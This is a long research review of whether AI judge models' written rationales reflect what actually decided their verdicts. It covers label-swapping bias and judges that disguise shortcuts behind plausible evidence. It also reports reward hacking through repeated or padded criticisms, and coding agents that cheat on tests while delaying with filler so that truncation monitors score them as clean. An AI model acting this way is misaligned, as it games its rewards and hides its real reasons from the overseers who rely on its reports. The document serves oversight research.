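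Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each judged 1,000 pairs of summaries. Without labels, Mistral-7B preferred the first summary in 550 pairs. With the language-model label on that summary, Mistral-7B preferred it in all 1,000. Gemma-2-9B went from 540 to 1,000 and Zephyr-7B from 510 to 1,000. Even a badge meant to convey no information raised Gemma's count to 960. Since the texts gave the judges almost no reason to prefer either summary, any explanation that attributed these verdicts to the quality of the winning summary was probably wrong.

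Tapwal and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, structured reasoning, they told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Adding labels still cut Mistral's ties from 710 to 76 and raised the number of times it chose the first summary from 206 to 920. They treat structured reasoning as more vulnerable than a direct verdict because this count rose further. But the count for direct verdicts started at 550 and could not have risen by more than 450. With either method, the judge ended up following the label almost every time.

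The second remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, made the judge first write notes on each criterion and quote the passages that supported them. The judge could not edit the notes afterwards, and had to score the summaries from the notes alone before ranking them. With labels showing, the five judges now declared between 825 and 925 ties in 1,000 pairs and split the rest almost evenly. In another test, the judges saw false labels, gave a verdict, and then learned the true ones. They changed their verdicts 75% to 85% of the time under direct judging and structured reasoning, but 5% to 22% of the time under Proof-Before-Preference.

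A tie was usually the right verdict for these pairs. A judge used to provide a training reward must prefer the better answer when there is one, and a judge that resists labels by declaring ties hasn't shown that it can do this.

The study's measurements of the explanations are less reliable than its counts of verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues report that explanations changed greatly even when the verdict stayed the same, with an average distance between explanations of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, that would make the two explanations nearly opposite in meaning, which is hard to believe of two comments on the same summaries. They also contradict themselves about the false-label test, reporting in the main text that direct judges hardly followed false labels but describing the same judges in the appendix as strongly anchored by them.

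The paper reports no confidence intervals and no repeat runs with different random seeds. With 1,000 pairs, chance cannot explain a jump from 550 to 1,000, but it might explain some of the smaller differences between models.

### Whether leaving out the label makes a rationale unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that failing to mention a hint does not prove that a model's stated reasoning is unfaithful. A short text cannot list everything that influenced a large network's output. Reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete but not false, because it can still describe real steps towards the answer.

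A judge could easily leave out what prompted its criticism. Suppose the label "1950" prompts it to look for outdated claims, and it finds one. If its rationale cites the outdated claim but not the label, the rationale gives a reason that did count against the answer and omits only why the judge looked for it.

Zaman and Srivastava tested their objection on multiple-choice questions, using prompts that hinted at an answer. The hint was a Stanford professor's suggestion, an answer in the question's metadata, or black squares marking an answer. They first checked whether a model that left out the hint once would mention it in further attempts. With the professor's suggestion, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the hint rose to nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% for two small Llama models. With the metadata or black squares, extra attempts made little difference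 for these three models. They did more for Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, though still less than with the professor's suggestion.

They also measured whether reasoning that never mentions the hint can still carry its influence. They took the reasoning a model wrote after seeing the hint and gave it to the same model with the hint removed from the question:

indirect effect = P(hinted answer, given no hint and the reasoning written with the hint) − P(hinted answer, given no hint and the reasoning written without it)

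This difference would be about zero if the reasoning had no effect. For the professor's suggestion, it was clearly above zero in all three small models, so the reasoning had some effect. The metadata hint's direct effect was generally larger than its effect through the reasoning.

The objection is a good reason not to call every rationale that omits an influence a fabrication, but it is a weaker defense of the judges in the label-swapping studies. The prompts in those studies listed the verdict before the reason. A judge that follows this order writes its verdict before its explanation, so the label cannot have influenced the verdict through the explanation. The labels also resemble the metadata hints more than a professor's advice, and further attempts helped least with metadata hints.

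Neither label-swapping study collected several rationales per verdict, so GPT-4o might sometimes mention a date if asked again. It is unlikely to do so often, since none of the roughly 3,400 rationales mentioned one.

Whether a rationale is incomplete or false matters less in an audit than it does in theory. A developer who reads that A won because it was clearer will try to improve how the judge assesses clarity. If the date decided the verdict, that work is wasted, even if the judge also noticed that A was clear.

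A stricter test could distinguish rationales that leave out the real reason for a verdict from rationales that make false claims. If a judge calls text A clearer than text B under one labelling and B clearer than A under the other, at least one of those claims is false, because the texts haven't changed. Researchers could count such reversals in the rationales they already have, but neither label-swapping study reports a count.

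### Reasons before or after the verdict

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found that judges often did better when they gave the verdict before the reasons. A developer who wants the reasons to influence the verdict would naturally ask for the opposite order.

The judges, Qwen2.5-3B and gpt-oss-20b, decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met a list of criteria, one criterion at a time. They gave each true-or-false verdict in one of three ways: after writing a critique, before writing one, or without one. Each judge assessed answers from two small policies in both subjects, for a total of eight settings. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then decided whether each critique supported its verdict. In seven of the eight settings, critiques written after the verdict were more consistent with it than critiques written before it.

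Putting the verdict first also gave the highest accuracy in five of the eight settings, and in seven it made the verdicts least sensitive to changes in how strictly the judge was told to read the evidence. Zhang and colleagues then trained policies on the judgments and tested each on two benchmarks. The verdict-first arrangement produced the best average score in 12 of 16 comparisons, though many of the differences were small. It helped most when the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was the judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then give a verdict that matches it.

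The higher consistency is not evidence that the reasons caused the verdict. A language model writes from left to right, so a critique written after the verdict cannot affect it. It is also easier to justify a known verdict than to write a critique and then reach the verdict it supports. A judge that always rationalized would score very well on this measure. A judge that picked the newer answer and then praised its clarity would also score well, because greater clarity does support a verdict for that answer.

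A critique written before the verdict can affect it, and researchers can test whether it does. They could replace a critique that finds a serious error with one that finds none, leave the answer unchanged, and let the judge give its verdict. If the verdict stays the same, the critique probably didn't decide it. Zaman and Srivastava's indirect effect applies the same idea to reasoning and answers. When a judge's verdict contradicts its own critique, something other than the critique must have decided the verdict.

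Developers therefore face a trade-off when choosing whether a judge gives its verdict or its evidence first. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, verdict-first judges tended to be slightly better sources of reward, but they wrote their critiques after deciding, so the critiques could not have shaped the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues' results favor giving evidence first, because labels had far less effect on judges that had to quote their evidence before choosing. The two studies used different tasks and different small models, and neither tested whether changing the written evidence would have changed the verdict.

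### What checking an answer looks like

Some judgments contain work that a reader can repeat. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied judges that had to decide whether a stronger model's answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle was correct. In some runs, the judge saw only the answer and the stronger model's defence of it. In others, a critic also agreed or disagreed with the answer. Elasky and colleagues looked for several kinds of reasoning in what the judges wrote.

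Suppose a critic claims that a program fails when its input is an empty list. A judge verifies the claim if it traces the program line by line with an empty list and reports the result. It takes a shortcut if it accepts the program for looking like a standard solution. It rationalizes if it invents an explanation for accepting a wrong answer, for example by describing a safeguard that the program doesn't have. It relies on testimony if it just repeats the critic's claim and sides with it.

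The table shows how often the judges verified the answer when they reached a correct verdict. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers.

| Judge | Task | Verified without a critic | Verified with a critic | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 99% | 98% | 14.0 points |
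| Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 88% | 91% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 100% | 100% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | Programming | 82% | 31% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3-4B | Programming | 67% | 53% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The first three judges kept checking when a critic joined in, and they benefited from it. gpt-oss-20b mostly stopped checking, and the rate at which it checked fell to 16% when it was given only the critic's opening statement. The same judge can therefore reason quite differently depending on what else is in the prompt.

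These results don't prove that verification caused the gains. There were only five pairings of judge and critic, and in the two that failed, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The programming figures come from a sample of roughly 20 transcripts for each outcome type, and a simpler prompt cut Qwen3.5-35B's gain to 7.3 points.

Whether a judge checked the answer is also a separate question from whether its rationale is faithful. A judge that sides with the critic and says so may be describing a poor method faithfully. A judge that traces a program may have settled on its verdict beforehand and would have reached it whatever the trace showed. But a reader can repeat a trace to see whether it is correct, and can change a step to see whether the verdict changes too, which is not possible with a remark about clarity.

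Judges of advice or fiction have less to trace. They can quote the sentence they object to, as the evidence-first procedure requires, and a reader can confirm it is there. But the judge must also weigh that sentence against the rest of the answer, and can let a date or an author's education decide the verdict without writing anything a reader could show to be false.

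## Does scoring a rationale change the judge's reasons or only its account of them?

If a judge's rationales score higher after training, the judge may have begun to decide on better grounds, as supporters of scoring rationales expect. It may instead decide exactly as before and have learned which reasons its grader accepts, as opponents expect. A single reward can also produce a mixture of the two.

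### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a judge reaches each verdict either by checking the evidence, which gives the right verdict on 80% of pairs, or by picking the longer answer, which is right on 75%. When it checks, it reports what it found. When it picks the longer answer, it either admits this or cites evidence as if it had checked. A grader accepts 70% of the rationales that cite evidence, whether or not the judge checked, and 5% of those that only say an answer is longer. As in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the reward is the rationale score times the verdict score, but each score is simplified here to 1 or 0.

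| Judgment | Right verdict | Rationale accepted | Expected reward, verdict only | Expected reward, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the evidence and reports it | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Disguised shortcut: picks the longer answer, cites evidence | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.525 |
| Admitted shortcut: picks the longer answer, says so | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.0375 |

Verdict-only training rewards a shortcut equally whether the judge disguises it or admits it, so the judge has no incentive to hide it. The product gives the disguised shortcut 14 times the reward of the admitted one, but it gives checking only 7% more than the disguised shortcut.

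How fast the judge changes depends on how training turns rewards into behaviour. In a common simplification, each step multiplies the share of a behaviour by e^(0.1 × expected reward), then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%. A judge that starts with equal shares would develop like this:

| Stage | Checks | Disguised shortcut | Admitted shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
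| 100 steps, verdict only | 45.2% | 27.4% | 27.4% |
| 100 steps, product | 58.5% | 41.2% | 0.3% |
| 600 steps, verdict only | 90.9% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 600 steps, product | 89.1% | 10.9% | 0.0% |

After 100 steps, the judge trained on the product takes the shortcut less often than the verdict-only judge (41.5% of the time against 54.8%). But it mentions the shortcut in its rationale in fewer than 1% of these cases, while the verdict-only judge still does so in half. Under the product, disguised shortcuts are more common than they were at the start. The early drop comes entirely from cases in which the rationale mentioned the shortcut, because training that removes the mention also removes the shortcut that came with it. By step 600, the verdict-only judge takes the shortcut slightly less often than the other judge, because checking earns 0.05 more than the shortcut under its reward and only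 0.035 more under the product.

These figures assume independence in two places. The first is the multiplication of the two rates, which assumes that, for each kind of judgment, the grader accepts rationales for right and wrong verdicts equally often. This assumption matters little, because a wrong verdict earns nothing whatever its rationale, and one can read the 70% as the acceptance rate among right verdicts.

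Much more depends on the assumption that the grader accepts evidence equally often whether or not the judge used it. A judge that has checked the answers should name the real fault more often than one that hasn't. If the grader accepts 70% of the genuine rationales and fewer than 68% of the disguised ones, the product favours checking by a wider margin than verdict-only training does. If it accepts only 40% of the disguised ones, they earn 0.30 against 0.56 for checking, and training removes them quickly. A better grader therefore makes the judge check more often, but admitting the shortcut still earns the least, so the judge has no incentive to say when it hasn't checked.

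Supporters of rationale scores can also reply that the disguised shortcut is harder to maintain than the example suggests. A judge that leans towards A because A is longer still has to find a fault in B that the grader will accept, which takes much of the same work as checking B properly. If the judge writes its evidence first, that evidence can become the basis of the verdict. Later words depend on earlier ones, which causes conditional spillover in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*. Here the same dependence could help the judge, because after writing down a serious error in A, it may no longer choose A.

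This requires the verdict to still be open when the judge starts to write. A judge that has settled on A in its scratchpad, or before writing anything, is likely to look for faults only in B.

### How judges have gamed rationale scores

Judges have already raised their rationale scores without judging any better. Before Wang and colleagues settled on F1, they tried scoring rationales by recall, the share of the annotators' criticisms that the judge also makes. Extra criticisms can raise recall but never lower it, so the judge learned to write far too many. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

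F1 discourages a judge from raising its recall by listing many criticisms. If the annotators made four criticisms, a judge that makes four and matches three of theirs has a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.75. A judge that makes 20 and matches all four has perfect recall, but its F1 is 0.33 because only a fifth of its criticisms match.

When Wang and colleagues trained the judge for longer with F1, it began to raise its reward for reasons in another way, by repeating identical criticisms. That reward rose implausibly, its outputs grew excessively long, and its reward for verdicts fell. The researchers then instructed the grading model to check for repeated arguments first.

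A judge can raise its average score by giving up some right verdicts, even though only right verdicts can earn the bonus. Suppose a right verdict scores 1 and the bonus adds another 1. A judge that is right 75% of the time and earns the bonus on 40% of its right verdicts averages 0.75 × 1.4 = 1.05. If repetition raises the bonus rate to 60% while accuracy drops to 70%, the average rises to 0.70 × 1.6 = 1.12.

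The Qwen team matches reasons one to one, so a repeated reason can't count twice. But under average precision, a reason that matches nothing lowers the score only if a matching reason comes after it. A judge can therefore add guesses to the end of its list without lowering its score, and one of them may match. The team limits judges to a fixed number of reasons when it tests them but not when it trains them.

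Anyone who read these outputs would notice the repetition or padding. If a judge instead cited one real fault that played no part in its verdict, the rationale would show no such sign. The team's attempt to reward the rationale alone is more relevant to that case. The resulting verdicts contradicted the judge's own reasons, so a judge can evidently learn to write reasons that score well without following them. Multiplying the rationale score by the verdict score discourages such contradictions, but it would do so equally well if the judge chose its verdict first and fitted the reasons to it.

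When Wang and colleagues rewarded the judge's reasons even when its verdict was wrong, its criticisms at first came to match the annotators' about as well as before, but later in training the match stopped improving or got worse.

### What graders can and cannot recognize

The worked example assumed a grader that can't tell evidence the judge used from evidence it cited but didn't use. Some real graders have trouble with the easier task of telling sound criticisms from flawed ones. On the 49 judgments that Wang and colleagues labelled by hand, the three models that graded without a reference rationale agreed with the human label 73%, 49% and 27% of the time. Tossing a coin would give about 50%. A grader that accepted nearly every criticism could score 27% if most of the criticisms were flawed, but other mistakes could also produce that score.

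A reference rationale helped every model, but the grader Wang and colleagues used in training was GPT-5 mini, which costs $2 per million tokens, compared with $15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even with a reference, it was wrong about one time in seven. That error rate was measured before any judge had trained against the grader and could learn which errors it misses.

*EnGRICH*, published in October 2026, grades in more detail. One model writes a list of key points that a good critique of the pair should cover. A second model marks each point as correctly covered, missing or misstated, and the score is

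keypoint F1 = 2m ÷ (2m + u + 2e)

where *m* is the number of points the judge covered correctly, *u* the number it missed and *e* the number it misstated. A judge that covers three of five points, misses one and misstates one scores 6 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.67. Misstating a point costs more than leaving it out, which discourages bluffing. But the formula ignores any claim that touches none of the listed points, so a false criticism of something else costs nothing.

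Better grading solves only part of the problem, because these graders all assess whether a criticism is right, not whether the judge relied on it. If the answer that blames Louis XVI contains historical errors, a perfect grader would accept them as the reason for rejecting it, even from a judge that chose the other answer for its length. How often graders accept a rationale that hides a shortcut therefore depends on how often the judge can find a real fault to cite, and more capable judges will find one more often.

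### The disappearance of one-sided praise

The Qwen team had DeepSeek-R1 check its judges' reasons for seven kinds of flaw. The largest change was in one-sided praise, where the judge praises one answer without comparing it with the other. This flaw appeared in 17.76% of reasons before training, 61.97% after verdict-only training, and 0.05% after training with the combined reward, which also scores the rationale. Reasons about only format, length or tone also became much more common under verdict-only training, as did claims too vague to check. With the combined reward, reasons of the first kind were at roughly their original level, and vague claims almost disappeared.

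The team thinks that scoring rationales fixes the judge's reasoning. In its view, the verdict-only judge often picks a winner first and praises it afterwards, while the judge with scored rationales makes real comparisons. By the team's count, 98.7% of the reasons given by the judge with scored rationales include specific evidence.

The same numbers would also fit a judge whose verdicts are no better grounded but whose rationales no longer show the clearest sign of the problem. A developer who read the verdict-only judge's rationales would soon see that most of its reasons compare nothing, and would distrust its verdicts. A reason such as "Response B is more detailed" may even be a fairly accurate report of a preference for length, much like the admitted shortcut in the worked example. After training with the combined reward, the developer would find specific evidence in almost every rationale,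 whatever the verdicts were based on.

The fall is less informative than it looks because of how the team built its score. The team told GPT-5 to keep only problems and errors when it split the annotators' comments into separate reasons, and told the grading model to give no credit for vague descriptions of a fault. Plain praise can hardly ever match a list of faults, so the reward directly discourages it. We would expect a drop to nearly zero whether or not the judge had changed how it decides. The rise under verdict-only training is more informative about the judge, because that reward did not depend on how the reasons were written.

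The judge's rationale consistency rose, meaning that it named more of the faults the annotators had named, so it was not simply inventing its evidence. But it learned to cite specifics almost every time while recovering little more than a third of the annotators' reasons, which suggests that citing specifics was easier to learn than identifying the faults the annotators saw.

Wang and colleagues compared the vocabulary of their two judges, and the difference has the same two possible explanations. The judge trained with the bonus used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, and the verdict-only judge used 1,633. Words such as "incorrect" and especially "unusable", its most distinctive word, were typical of the first judge, and "comprehensive" and "clear" were typical of the second. A person who uses more varied and more critical words has probably looked more closely. But a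 judge might also pick up severe words because they resemble what annotators write.

### Better verdicts as evidence of real change

If scoring changed only the judge's account of its reasons, its verdicts would be no better than those of a judge scored only on its verdicts. The Qwen team, Wang and colleagues, and *R-Align* all report better verdicts, and these gains are the best evidence that scoring also changes how judges decide.

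The Qwen team's detailed results support this. On JudgeBench, its 14-billion-parameter judge gained 11.1 points on knowledge questions and 12.5 on mathematics, where a judge has to check something to be right. The 30-billion-parameter judge rose from 76.2% to 95.2% on code, but these scores fit a set of only 42 problems, so the gain would be eight problems. Both judges also improved, by 3.4 and 6.2 points, on the conversation part of RM-Bench, a test designed to catch a preference for style. A judge that had only learned to disguise that preference should not have improved there.

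*EnGRICH* gives reason for caution. It compares several rewards on the same two base models, using 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of which have human critiques. The table shows average accuracy across seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Verdict only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| Consistency with human reasons, on the 12,000 pairs | 65.9% | 66.6% |
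| *EnGRICH* | 69.2% | 70.3% |

In this comparison, the method of Wang and colleagues was barely better than verdict-only training on one model and slightly worse on the other. The reward for consistency with human reasons, which resembles the Qwen team's, came close to verdict-only training but did not beat it. It used only a fifth of the data, so the close result may count in its favour. The team that ran the comparison was proposing a competing method and may have tuned that method more carefully. Even so, the comparison shows that adding a rationale score does not reliably improve verdicts.

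*EnGRICH* did improve the judge's verdicts, but part of the gain came from a retry step rather than from scoring. When every attempt at a pair ends in the wrong verdict, the method shows the judge which key points it missed and lets it try again, without revealing the right answer. With this step but no keypoint score, the Gemma judge averaged 68.2% over the seven benchmarks. Adding the score raised the average to 70.3%. Among its right verdicts, the share with unsound critiques fell from 25.8% to 17.1%.

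The judge's accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the key points. *EnGRICH* normally keeps training the model that writes them, rewarding it when its key points rank the judge's critiques in the right order. When the researchers stopped training that model before the judge's training began, the judge's average fell to 66.7%, below the average for verdict-only training. This fits the worked example, where the result depends on whether the grader can tell a judge that checked from one that didn't.

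Training with the *EnGRICH* judge also improved a small policy's instruction-following. Its score on IFEval, a test that programs can check, rose from 84.8% to 87.1%. When the policy was trained with the verdict-only Gemma judge instead, its score fell to 83.7%.

Scoring can therefore improve the basis of a judge's verdicts. But a judge that goes from 70% to 79% accuracy has changed its verdict on only some of the pairs, and the average doesn't show how it decides the others. It may check more answers, still decide the rest by length, and cite evidence for all of them. The worked example produces this mixture after 100 steps.

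Better verdicts don't prove that the written reasons produced them. Training on human reasons might teach a judge to notice errors as it reads, before it writes anything. That would satisfy a developer who only wanted a good reward, but one who wanted to audit the judge still wouldn't know whether a given rationale describes how it reached its verdict.

### Rewarding what a critique does

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, published in August 2026, compared rewards for critics and directly measured whether the text of a critique had any effect. Its critics give no verdicts, only feedback that a second model, the actor, uses to revise a draft. Besides rewarding feedback that looked good and revisions that were better, the paper tested a third reward, TAIScore. For this reward, a grader saw the draft, feedback and revision together and assessed whether the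 feedback identified a real weakness, whether the actor followed it, and whether that aspect of the draft improved.

The drafts averaged 72.33 on WritingBench, a test of writing. The revisions scored as follows:

| Feedback the actor received | Average score of the revision |
|---|---|
| None | 73.30 |
| Generic advice | 73.34 |
| From the critic rewarded for good-looking feedback | 74.23 |
| From the critic rewarded for better revisions | 74.44 |
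| From the TAIScore critic | 75.11 |
| From the TAIScore critic, but written about a different draft | 72.88 |

The misplaced feedback is the most useful control because it came from the same critic and had the same general form, but led to less improvement than giving no feedback. The content of the matched feedback must therefore have caused most of the improvement.

In a separate test without training, a grader rated feedback from larger critics more highly, but the revisions based on that feedback were hardly better on average. How good a critique seems is therefore an unreliable guide to how much it improves the revision, which is a problem for any reward based only on how good the critique seems.

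These critics worked in an easier setting than judges do, because the actor had to read their feedback to use it. A judge writes a rationale for its own verdict and may not need the rationale to reach it. If giving a judge a rationale about a different pair rarely changed its verdict, rewarding it for better rationales would mostly improve text that has little effect on its verdicts.

### Rewards that agree and rewards that conflict

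*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) cites a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) that classifies pairs of rewards, one for the reasoning and one for the outcome, as aligned, orthogonal or conflicting. When the two conflict, training can preserve unwanted behaviour while suppressing any discussion of it.

The framework carries over naturally to judges when applied to individual pairs of answers. The rewards are aligned when the label is based on a real fault and the reference rationale names that fault, because looking for the fault then earns both rewards. They are orthogonal when the rationale score depends on something unrelated to the verdict, such as whether the text is polite. They conflict when the label is based on something the grader won't accept as a reason. For example, an annotator may have preferred an answer because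 it was longer but written that it was clearer.

If the pairs in the worked example were so hard that checking gave the right verdict only 70% of the time, checking would earn 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, less than the 0.525 for the disguised shortcut. Training would then move the judge towards picking the longer answer and citing evidence for it. Verdict-only training would also teach the shortcut, which gives the right verdict 75% of the time, but it would not reward the judge for hiding it.

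Scoring is therefore most dangerous on pairs that the judge can't assess or whose labels reflect a bias, especially if a model wrote the reference rationales to justify those labels. A dataset usually contains both aligned and conflicting pairs, so a judge could learn to check the responses in easy pairs and make up reasons for hard ones, while its average accuracy rises.

### Coding agents and judges

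The clearest cases of conflict come from coding agents. Baker and colleagues found that light pressure on an agent's reasoning improved its behaviour, but that under heavier pressure the agent learned to hide its cheating. Zhou and Tao show that developers can learn little from a good score once an agent does this.

Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to write short programs. The model could see one test for each program, and its reward depended on that test. It could cheat by writing code that did nothing but return the expected output. Other tests that did not affect the reward made it possible to detect this cheating.

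A model can settle on such a cheat very early, so Zhou and Tao's monitor cut the model's reasoning off near the beginning, prompted it for an immediate answer, and checked whether that answer matched the program the model eventually wrote. One version did this at a single point, a quarter of the way through, and another at five points. Training penalized attempts in which the model settled on its answer earlier than in other attempts at the same problem. On examples collected beforehand, both versions were moderately good at telling cheating from honest work.

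They trained three models with each version, changing only the random seed. All six models ended with a median monitor score of zero, the best possible, but the share of their programs that passed the visible test and failed a hidden one ranged from 9.4% to 93.8%. The models that cheated nearly every time had learned to begin with generic planning and filler, which delayed the decision to cheat until after the point the monitor checked. Among the models trained with the single-point version, the one that cheated most had the lowest average monitor score.

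Zhou and Tao tested six small models on one type of task, with training settings chosen to make cheating frequent, so their result can't show how common this is. But it suggests that once training has pushed a score to its limit, as with the Qwen team's 0.05% of one-sided praise, the score no longer distinguishes a model that has improved from one that has learned to satisfy the measurement.

Judges, however, gain less reward than these agents do from hiding a shortcut. An agent that honestly attempts a hard task usually gets no reward, but a judge that guesses between two verdicts is right about half the time, so a shortcut adds less to its reward.

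Another difference is that an agent can avoid a monitor's penalty for talk of cheating by leaving that talk out, whereas a judge whose reasons are compared with an annotator's has to identify the right fault to score well. To do that, it must at some point have examined the answer. This is a good reason to expect rationale scores to cause more real improvement than penalties on an agent's reasoning did. It doesn't apply to graders without a reference, which a judge can satisfy with anything that sounds right.

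In other respects, shortcuts are harder to detect in judges than in agents. An agent that cheats leaves a program that developers can test, and Zhou and Tao could count the cheating with tests the model never saw. A judge that takes a shortcut to the right verdict gives the same verdict as one that checked, so developers can detect the shortcut only by changing the pair, for example by swapping irrelevant labels.

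### The missing measurement

The published comparisons of rationale-scored and verdict-only judges measure accuracy and agreement with human reasons. Neither measure shows whether a rationale states what decided the verdict. A study that tested this before and after rationale training would do more to settle the dispute than the existing comparisons, but none appears to have been published.

For such a study, researchers could run the label-swapping test on the two judges from an existing comparison, which differ only in their reward, and on the model both started from. If the rationale-scored judge's verdicts change less often when the labels change, scoring has altered how it decides. If they change as often as before but its rationales mention the labels less, scoring has altered only its account of how it decides. The worked example predicts some of both effects.

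Training can't make a judge mention the labels less if it never mentions them, so the study would need to start with one that sometimes does, as Qwen3-235B did. It would also need to train the judge for a long time, because in Wang and colleagues' work the repeated criticisms appeared only late in training.

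## Can hidden reasons be detected, and can training bring them back into view?

Scoring rationales would be much less risky if developers could detect when training had hidden a judge's real reasons and could train the judge to show them again. The simplest check is to have a monitor read the judge's reasoning and flag anything suspicious. But Zhou and Tao found that a coding model can cheat almost every time and still get a perfect score from its monitor.

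### Why a clean reading proves little

Zhou and Tao tested their monitors before training any model against them, as a careful developer would. They used 256 recorded programs, half of them cheating, and required each monitor to rank cheating programs above honest ones clearly more often than chance. The two monitors that cut the reasoning short ranked a random pair of one cheating and one honest program correctly 73% and 75% of the time. A third monitor, a simple classifier that read the model's activations, scored 78%. A language model that read the reasoning and the program did no better than chance, so they left it out of training.

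The table shows the results of training against the two monitors that passed by cutting the reasoning short. A score of 1 means the model had settled on its final program as early as the monitor could measure, which usually indicates cheating in this setting.

| Monitor used in training | Median monitor score at the end | Programs that cheated, by run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 98.4% |
| Cuts at five points | 0 in all three runs | 15.6%, 88.3%, 93.8% |
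| One cut, a quarter of the way through | 0 in all three runs | 9.4%, 13.3%, 93.0% |

Zhou and Tao did not keep the scores from each training step, so they can't show the score falling while the cheating continued.

A score of zero was easy to reach because the penalty was relative and a model could always reduce it by delaying its answer a little more. The rules required at least 40 words of reasoning, which left room for filler. In one run, all 128 final attempts began with nearly the same sentence about carefully reading the tests. Of the 120 that cheated, 119 then returned the answer that the visible test expected.

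The activation classifier failed because Zhou and Tao had tested it at the end of the program, but the training code read it after an added question about whether the model had answered truthfully. There, its score was about one billionth from the first recorded step, so it put almost no pressure on the model. All three models cheated at least 95% of the time. A developer looking only at the score would have seen an excellent result throughout.

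A monitor that searches an AI judge's rationales for remarks about length could falsely reassure developers in the same way, so they would also need to test the judge's verdicts, for example by checking whether the verdicts change when irrelevant labels are swapped.

### Cutting the reasoning short or altering it

Researchers can also test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Zhou and Tao credit Lanham and colleagues (2023) with doing this through truncation, which cuts the reasoning off early, and corruption, which alters its content. Both tests require a judge that writes its reasons before its verdict.

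In the invented example below, two judges eventually choose answer A. A researcher cuts off each judge's text at three points and asks the judge for a verdict many times at each point.

| Text the judge keeps | First judge chooses A | Second judge chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 50% |
| First half | 96% | 55% |
| All of it | 97% | 97% |

The first judge had practically decided before it wrote anything. The second judge's verdict depended on something in the second half of its text. The row with no text matters because, with only two possible verdicts, a judge that guesses will match its final choice half the time.

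Truncation shows when a judge settled on a verdict but not why. The first judge may have noticed the historical errors in answer B as it read. A rationale about those errors would then be true, even though it was written too late to affect the verdict. But the judge may just as easily have preferred the longer answer.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) used a finer version of this test. It restored the reasoning piece by piece and counted a piece as consequential if it changed the probability of the final answer by more than 0.10, with at least 95% confidence. On difficult science questions, 41.9% of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning traces contained at least one such piece. On ethical judgments about real-life conflicts, which are closer to a judge's work, only 15.0% of the smaller gpt-oss-20b's traces did. The two models differ, so the type of question may not explain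 the whole gap. The test can also miss reasoning that matters, for example when a model makes the same point twice and either mention would have been enough.

A corruption test is harder to interpret when the verdict stays the same. If a researcher changes "B contains historical errors" to "B is accurate" and the judge still chooses A, it may have ignored the text, or it may have reread answer B, found the errors again and corrected the false statement.

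Truncating or corrupting a judge's reasoning can show whether the verdict depends on that text, but not what produced the text. If the label "1950" made a judge look for an outdated claim, deleting the resulting criticism might reverse the verdict without revealing the label's influence. To detect that influence, a researcher has to change the prompt.

These tests are most trustworthy when the judge has not trained on their results. Zhou and Tao's models learned to write filler that did more than delay the answer past the exact points where the monitors cut the reasoning, because a cut at 30%, which neither monitor used, gave similar readings.

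### How well models control their reasoning

Researchers can also estimate the risk by asking models to shape their reasoning in a particular way and counting how often they succeed. They call this success rate controllability. A model that can't keep a word out of its private reasoning when told to probably can't keep a plan out either.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, describes a test with more than 13,000 tasks. Each pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid a certain word. Current frontier models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher figure, 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model.

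The models usually understood what they were supposed to do. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.2 had to avoid the word "XOR" but used it, noted the mistake in its reasoning, and then used it four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised controllability by at most four percentage points.

The same models followed such instructions in their final answers 37.8% to 69.3% of the time. A judge's rationale is part of its final answer, so a judge can shape its rationale much more easily than its scratchpad. This supports the view that a scratchpad is better evidence than a rationale, at least for models of that generation.

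In September 2026 OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, which controlled its reasoning much more often than earlier models did. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes figures from the model's system card for reasoning of between 750 and 1,250 tokens. Astra controlled its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports the same figures. An earlier result of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking is not comparable, because it applies to reasoning of 10,000 characters, which is probably about twice as long.

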